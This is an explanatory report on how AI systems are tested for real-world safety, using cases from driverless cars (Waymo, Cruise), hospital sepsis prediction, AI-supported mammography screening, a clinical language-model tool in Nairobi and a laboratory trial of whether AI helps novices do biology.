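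Past crashes are another source of scenarios. Waymo (2023) lists reconstructions of fatal crashes among its evidence, alongside tests of how well the car avoids collisions. One such study simulated Waymo's software in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When the software replaced the driver who had set off the crash, it avoided every one. This result is less impressive than it sounds because many of these drivers were speeding or ran a red light, which the software would rarely do. Human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

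### Making rare events common

A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful miles. Testers avoid this with importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events much more common than they are in reality, then correct the results for the difference.

Suppose the car in front brakes very hard in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the driverless car then hits it 1% of the time. That makes one crash per million encounters, so it would take about 100 million ordinary encounters to see 100 crashes. The tester instead makes the car in front brake hard in half of all runs, and now 20,000 runs produce 100 crashes. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of one:

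100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million

In general, each simulated crash is weighted by f/g, where f is how often the situation occurs on the road and g is how often it occurs in the simulator. This gives the same answer as before with 5,000 times fewer runs. A University of Michigan team reported in 2023 that a more elaborate version, in which simulated drivers learn when to try a dangerous manoeuvre, made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

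The same university hosts a newer test intended for outside assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that were not previously known to be a problem for it. A much cruder test would have failed a system this bad, so the result is better evidence for the value of testing before release than for the method's ability to certify a very good car.

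For a very good car, the accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends mainly on f, the assumed frequency of hard braking. If drivers brake hard twice as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and extra simulator runs won't reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that nobody put into the simulator.

Developers check a simulator against the road in several ways. They can compare simulated braking distances and sensor readings with measurements from a track, and see whether the simulated car behaves as the real one did in the same traffic. They can also compare whole distributions, such as the gaps drivers leave or how often they brake hard. The best check is to predict the rate of some event in a new area before the cars drive there, then compare the prediction with what happens. These checks work well for common events but are weakest for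 fatal crashes, because there are hardly any real ones to compare with the simulated ones.

Learned world models have made it much easier to create test scenarios. These models are neural networks trained on recordings of driving to predict what a car's sensors will pick up next, given what the car does. In 2025 the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras and lets the user change the weather, the road or the other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo described a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that also generates readings from lidar, the laser sensor its cars use to measure distance. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes included an elephant in the road and a tornado.

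Such a model saves much of the work of building scenes by hand, but the tester can't learn from it how often elephants turn up, which is needed for f. The model is also likely to be least accurate in situations that were rare in its training data. If the driving software was trained on the same recordings, both may be wrong about the same things, much as separately written programs shared faults in the experiment Butler and Finelli cited.

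### California's permits and the end of Cruise

California lets companies put self-driving cars on its roads in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, when the public can use the cars. To test without a driver, a company must keep a communication link to each car, inform local authorities, and give police and firefighters instructions for dealing with the vehicles. To carry passengers, it also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which lets companies charge for driverless rides only after they move from a pilot service to deployment.

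In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring companies to complete at least 50,000 test miles in a car before moving to the next stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A minimum like this could stop a company that has barely tested its cars, but companies would need other evidence to show that their cars are safe.

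Both agencies had let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), reach the last stage by August 2023, when it won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Chen and Shladover found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, using about three-quarters of a million driverless miles from Cruise and a million from Waymo. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software wrongly registered the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet.

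Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise had not drawn officials' attention to the dragging. The company halted driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

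The fines were trivial next to the loss of the business. The crash was only partly responsible for that loss. GM also cited growing competition and the expense of expanding, and the company's handling of the regulators contributed heavily. Still, the case shows why a developer may want far more testing than the injury to one person would seem to justify. In the earlier formula, H for the company included losing permission to operate. The case also shows how a simulated test can stop too early. A test that ended at the first impact would have recorded one collision, probably attributed it to the human driver, and missed how the software then made things worse.

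### Waymo's record

Waymo kept expanding. It completed its first million miles without anyone at the wheel in early 2023, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By the end of June 2026 it had driven more than 270 million such miles, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, with passengers paying for many of them, compared with 12.5 years for Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars. The 11 billion miles would still take Waymo about 55 years.

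The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
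|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Side or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The intervals for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists include 1, so the data are compatible with no difference, and there were too few of these crashes to conclude much.

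These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a crash. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people report only about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. They kept 64, which gives a rate of 1.28. To erase Waymo's advantage, they would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 incidents they excluded. Among the incidents from all companies that they judged too minor to report, the police appeared in the records of only 16%.

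Waymo's own figures cover more miles and show larger reductions, with 82% fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers over 220.6 million miles to the end of March 2026. Its cars were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 340, and 6 with pedestrians, against an expected 81. Rear-end injury crashes were only about half the expected number, at 73 instead of 139, and these include cases where someone else ran into the Waymo car. The longer record also shows a clear reduction in cyclist crashes, with 9 against an expected 56. The peer-reviewed version of this analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles.

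The choice of human comparison group makes a big difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and count only crashes recorded by police. Waymo has a good case for weighting by location, because it compares like with like, but the result then depends on a model of how risk varies between streets. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%.

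Insurance claims avoid some of these difficulties. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which often brake automatically in emergencies, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in the study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it examines only the mix of crash types, combining all driverless operators. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This is consistent with the Waymo results but cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

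Deaths are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but their data imply that human drivers would have only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have a one-in-three chance of having none. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six over 270 million miles. Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes since the study. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another driver then hit the rider. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time, so even if there were no others, deaths alone would not quite show that Waymo is safer at the usual 5% significance level.

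The evidence is better for the larger group of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Through the end of March, Waymo had three such crashes, compared with the 50 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance in such a small count, that is a reduction of at least 80%. Serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes, so it would be surprising if Waymo's death rate were as high as human drivers'. This is still an inference, and it would not account for a fault that rarely hurts anyone but kills when it does.

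Streetsblog NYC (2026) argued that human driving is far too low a bar for driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues concede that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that its cars replace this mix of drivers, and that it has also tested them in simulation against a model of a sober, attentive driver.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, raised other objections in a March 2026 report by The Verge. One was that Waymo's cars have driven, in total, only about 0.004% of the miles Americans drive in a year. That affects how well its cities represent the country, but it has little to do with the confidence intervals, which depend on how many crashes Waymo has had and how big the difference is. The group also pointed out that many Waymo cars drive around with nobody inside to injure. Waymo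 answered that an empty car can still injure people outside it. Both points are valid. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. But empty cars can't explain why there were 68% fewer crashes.

### New cities and new software

Waymo's safety record in one city does not necessarily predict its record in another. In the IIHS data, its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, though that figure is based on two crashes.

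Jang approaches the problem as an insurer who has to set a price before there are any local claims. The standard method combines a city's own record with the average for all cities, giving the city's record more weight as its data accumulate. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang finds that the four cities' own records deserve weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. Information from similar cities should help, but detecting the benefit of Jang's measure of similarity would take data from about twelve cities. Phoenix's record is therefore informative about risk in Miami, but insurers can't yet say precisely how much.

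Waymo begins in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel. It then offers rides without one to employees, then to people on an interest list, and finally to everyone. In Houston, the interest list opened in February 2026 and the public service in August. Waymo runs a separate round of driverless tests for freeways. When it began using a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put specialists back behind the wheel, even though the driving system already had a long record in other vehicles.

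New software raises the same question more often. Jang argues that Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 systems are different risks. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS data fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so the updates don't seem to have undone the gains so far. But averages can hide a specific fault. In late 2025 Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, including some after an update meant to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, so the injury statistics didn't include these incidents.

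A company with a large fleet can at least detect a bad update quickly. Waymo's cars drive about 550,000 miles a day and, at their usual rate, have about three injury crashes a week. If an update went to every car and made them as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about 15 a week, and the company would notice within days. Detecting the problem this way would mean roughly 12 extra crashes, which is a reason to send the update to a few cars first. Fatal crashes are too rare to reveal a bad update this quickly, because even at the human rate this fleet would have only about one every twelve weeks.

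Road miles, replays and generated scenarios have all become cheap in the two decades since driverless cars became a serious commercial project. Opening a new city now takes months, whereas the first public driverless service, in Phoenix, came eleven years after Google started. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that development took so long because safety limited how much driving each round of improvement could add.

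Evidence about deaths is still slow to collect, and people outside the company still bear part of the risk. Checking the results also takes a lot of work. Teoh and colleagues had to sort through 1,692 reports by hand to find 736 usable crashes, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not. Waymo's results show that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver on the streets where it has operated, but they are not evidence that a competitor's car is safe.

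## Hospital AI: the Epic sepsis model and the MASAI screening trial

Hospitals, like cities, usually get AI systems that others have tested elsewhere. Hundreds of American hospitals were already acting on alerts from a sepsis predictor made by the health-records company Epic Systems when outside researchers showed that it worked poorly. Researchers in Sweden instead tested AI in breast screening through MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, and waited almost five years for the final result.

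### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model used a patient's records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and it alerted staff if the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen.

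In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays by nearly 28,000 patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case. If they responded to every alert to catch sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to make 109 checks per case.

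The Michigan team also measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and treated each case as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspected.

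In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered by removing the later scores, in two steps, from data on 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
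| Also before any test or treatment order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most for an early warning, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered something before the patient met the criteria. Any model would probably do worse at that stage because fewer test results are available, but this one did no better than chance.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that had linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, and said that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. Michigan's threshold was 6, and Kamran and colleagues note that Epic itself recommended 5 to 8. A low threshold also should have reduced the number of missed cases, so it can't explain why the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic had a better point about the 183 sepsis patients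 whom the model flagged and clinicians had not treated promptly. The alerts could have helped these patients, though they made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

Epic then rebuilt the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 came out in November 2022, trained on each hospital's own data and using an international clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, and its AUROC fell only slightly when they excluded scores generated after clinicians had recognised the sepsis.

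Version 2 still raises many false alarms. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

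The Michigan check used scores and records that the hospital already had and exposed no patient to anything new. Neither expense nor risk to patients can explain why hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before such a check. The researchers blamed loose federal regulation and how easily hospitals could switch the model on inside software they already used.

### What a silent trial can and cannot find

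A hospital can do a similar check before anyone relies on a model. It connects the model to its live records and lets it score real patients as they arrive, but hides the scores from the clinicians. The researchers save each score when the model produces it and later compare the scores with which patients became ill. If the results are poor, they look for the cause, fix it and repeat the trial on new patients.

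*The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. No child received worse care because of the original fault.

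Silent trials also expose mistakes in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, which presents a system for running models inside medical records, gives the example of excluding patients based on information that becomes known only later. A developer might leave out everyone who went home within a day, but the live model has to score those patients too.

The main cost is time. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases its model catches, to within five percentage points. If the true share is 60%, it needs about

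1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370 sepsis cases

At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the 2026 study, that takes about 11,000 patient encounters. A hospital as busy as Michigan's would have that many in six weeks, while one with 1,000 a month would need almost a year. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical* found that silent evaluations of models that predict when patients will deteriorate lasted 4.4 months on average, and small clinical trials lasted 10.1 months.

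A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with the scores. They may ignore a correct alert because the last ten were wrong, or follow a wrong one against their better judgement. If they act on an alert, they can also change the outcome it predicted. A patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop sepsis, which makes a useful alert look like a false alarm. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the clinical definition treats as signs of a suspected infection, so the alert can help create the case it seems to have predicted.

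A silent trial is hard to arrange once a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals were using the alerts to care for patients, so the team had to evaluate version 2 while clinicians were responding to it. Sepsis rates after the switch were similar to earlier rates, which suggests that the clinicians' responses didn't distort the results much.

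Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on guidelines for silent trials, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like these trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. That seems a modest demand for a large hospital, but small ones would probably have to pool their patients, which could hide the local differences the trials are meant to find.

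### The MASAI trial

To find out how clinicians respond to a model's output, researchers have to run a trial in which clinicians see it. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of those readings. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

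Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to read the images before looking at the marks.

The design kept both risk and cost low. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the researchers analysed safety in the first 80,000 women before publishing anything else. The ethics authority waived written consent, so women received information with their screening invitation and could opt out. Only 172 of 106,106 did, so the trial avoided much of the skew that comes from testing only volunteers. Because the AI group needed fewer readings, the trial saved radiologists' time while it was running.

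| | With AI | Standard reading | Difference in rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 29% higher (9% to 51% higher) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1% higher (9% lower to 11% higher) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% lower |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 12% lower (35% lower to 18% higher) |

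The radiologists' judgement mattered to this result. They had instructions to call back women with risk scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 39% of these women. A silent trial could not have shown how often radiologists would overrule the software.

The last row is the trial's main outcome. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, within two years or before the next screening. They are often aggressive, and some are tumours that radiologists missed. The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* that it passed, since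 they could rule out a rate more than 18% higher.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as an established reduction, but the trial didn't show that. A gap of 11 cancers could easily be chance. By the formula for comparing two death rates in drug trials, confirming a true 12% reduction would take more than half a million women in each group. MASAI was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and that is what it was designed to do.

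It is also unclear how much the additional detections help. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, but some might never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. If the AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, the women in its group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

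In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the trial's size and realistic setting but points out that it was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

### When the software changes before the result arrives

| Date | Event |
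|---|---|
| April 2021 | First women join MASAI, using Transpara 1.7 |
| December 2022 | Last women join |
| 2023 | Safety results for the first 80,000 women |
| November 2024 | US regulator clears Transpara 2.1 |
| December 2024 | Version 2.1 becomes available to clinics; two years have passed since the last women joined |
| February 2025 | Results on cancers found and workload |
| January 2026 | Results on interval cancers |

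More money might have shortened the 20 months of enrolment, but not the two-year wait for interval cancers. By the time the main result came out, clinics had been able to buy a newer version of the AI for over a year.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. The new version, 2.1, gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Because both versions scored the same images, the researchers could examine the cancers on which the versions disagreed. Version 2.1 raised 58 to the highest score and moved 11 out of it. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the highest score to 89 of 200, compared with 90 for the old version.

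Version 2.1 would therefore probably find at least as many cancers as its predecessor in a trial like MASAI. The share of examinations that would go to two radiologists rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, so most of the reduction in workload should remain too. False alarms are harder to predict. Among women whom Norwegian radiologists had called back unnecessarily, the new version gave 31% the top score, compared with 25% for the old one. Radiologists might call back more healthy women if the software confirms their mistaken suspicions, but testing it on old images can't determine whether they would.

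Even a model that stays the same may need retesting when the equipment used with it changes. In one set of past mammograms, a software upgrade to the imaging machines roughly tripled the share of women that an AI system would have called back.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has tried to make updates less burdensome. A company normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect how safe or effective its device is. With a predetermined change control plan, it can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the original product. The plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). The company can then make the covered changes without another submission, but still needs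 one for changes the plan doesn't cover (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

For example, a company might plan to retrain its mammography model on images from another brand of scanner. The plan would specify how many cancers the test set must contain and how accurate the new version must be, and the company would release the update only if it passed. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the outset.

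The argument for these plans is that patients benefit from improvements sooner, and that companies must commit to a test before they know the result. A company that faces a long review for every update may also leave a known fault unfixed. The argument against them is that the company runs the test itself, and no regulator checks the result before patients are exposed to the new version.

If each version is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points, so the plan should compare every version with the one originally approved. The plan also needs to limit the number of attempts or correct for it. If a test wrongly passes an inferior version 5% of the time, a company that tries ten inferior versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, even with fresh test data for each attempt.

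Most devices also have no evidence of clinical effectiveness for a plan to preserve. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. Transpara's history is typical of how companies test updates without such plans. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market of artificial intelligence/machine learning-based* lists a test of version 1.6 with 18 radiologists and 240 images. For version 1.7, which MASAI later used, the company tested only the software by itself on past cases. The plans therefore remove a review of fairly modest evidence, and ending them would not bring back trials like MASAI.

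A better safeguard would be to run each new version silently beside the old one, then watch the results after the switch. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has called for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI. Such monitoring would quickly reveal a jump in callbacks, but a rise in interval cancers would still take years to show.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Testing a language model takes more work because its output is free text, and someone has to judge whether the advice is good. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, published a study of AI Consult. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found, but the clinicians still made every decision.

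The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A random half of the clinicians could see the tool's advice, while for the rest it ran silently. The researchers compared how often a serious warning remained unresolved at the end of a visit. At first the groups differed little. After Penda coached its staff and encouraged them to use the tool, the rate fell to about 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed near 40% among those who could not. The same model therefore had very different effects depending on how the clinics introduced it.

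To measure errors, 108 physicians graded a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results from ordinary care are encouraging, but OpenAI helped run the study of its own product. The graders also worked from written records, so they may have mistaken better notes for better care. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released newer models.

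The study didn't establish that patients in the AI group recovered better. In follow-up, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 24,000 patients in each group, which is more than the whole study had. The actual number would be even higher because patients who see the same clinician are not independent.

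## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology

Researchers concerned about biological weapons run comparisons similar to Penda Health's, but unlike Penda, they hope to find that AI doesn't improve people's work. By early 2025 they had reason to worry. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The research group Epoch AI found that models had passed expert level on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Such tests were reassuring when models scored poorly, but high scores don't show whether someone without training could use a model's knowledge at a laboratory bench, where much of the skill comes only with practice.

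An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. Earlier trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two previous laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven AI companies had reported an uplift trial for biological weapons. That company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, with no laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the American non-profit Active Site ran a far larger trial in a laboratory.

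### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

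The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Firewalls blocked the other group's access to AI tools. Neither group could ask outsiders for help, though both could read old forum posts.

Participants attempted five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The other two were warming up with pipettes and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. They could try each task as often as they liked.

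The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks, since anyone who fails at one of them can't make a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but before they knew who had used AI.

### What the novices achieved

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
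|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the result is consistent with AI doubling the success rate or cutting it to a third.

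The results on individual tasks are a little more favourable to AI. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference was significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, which weakens the evidence. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

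Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, the AI group had the higher completion rate. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. For each task, they used a model to estimate the chance that AI helped people progress further, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. A modest benefit is therefore likely, though far from proven.

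Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. Participants also may not have used the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, for example, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. But neither uploading more images nor using AI more heavily predicted success at growing cells, so it is unclear how much using the models better would have helped.

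The results surprised most people who tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. A true rate of 27% with AI is hard to reconcile with the data, since the 95% confidence interval for that group is about 2% to 13%.

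### Why small trials miss small effects

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI doubled the share of novices who succeed from 6% to 12%, a small trial could miss it. In a group of 76, a true rate of 6% produces between two and eight successes about nine times in ten, while a rate of 12% usually produces between five and fourteen. These ranges overlap, so a real doubling can easily look like no effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's significance test.

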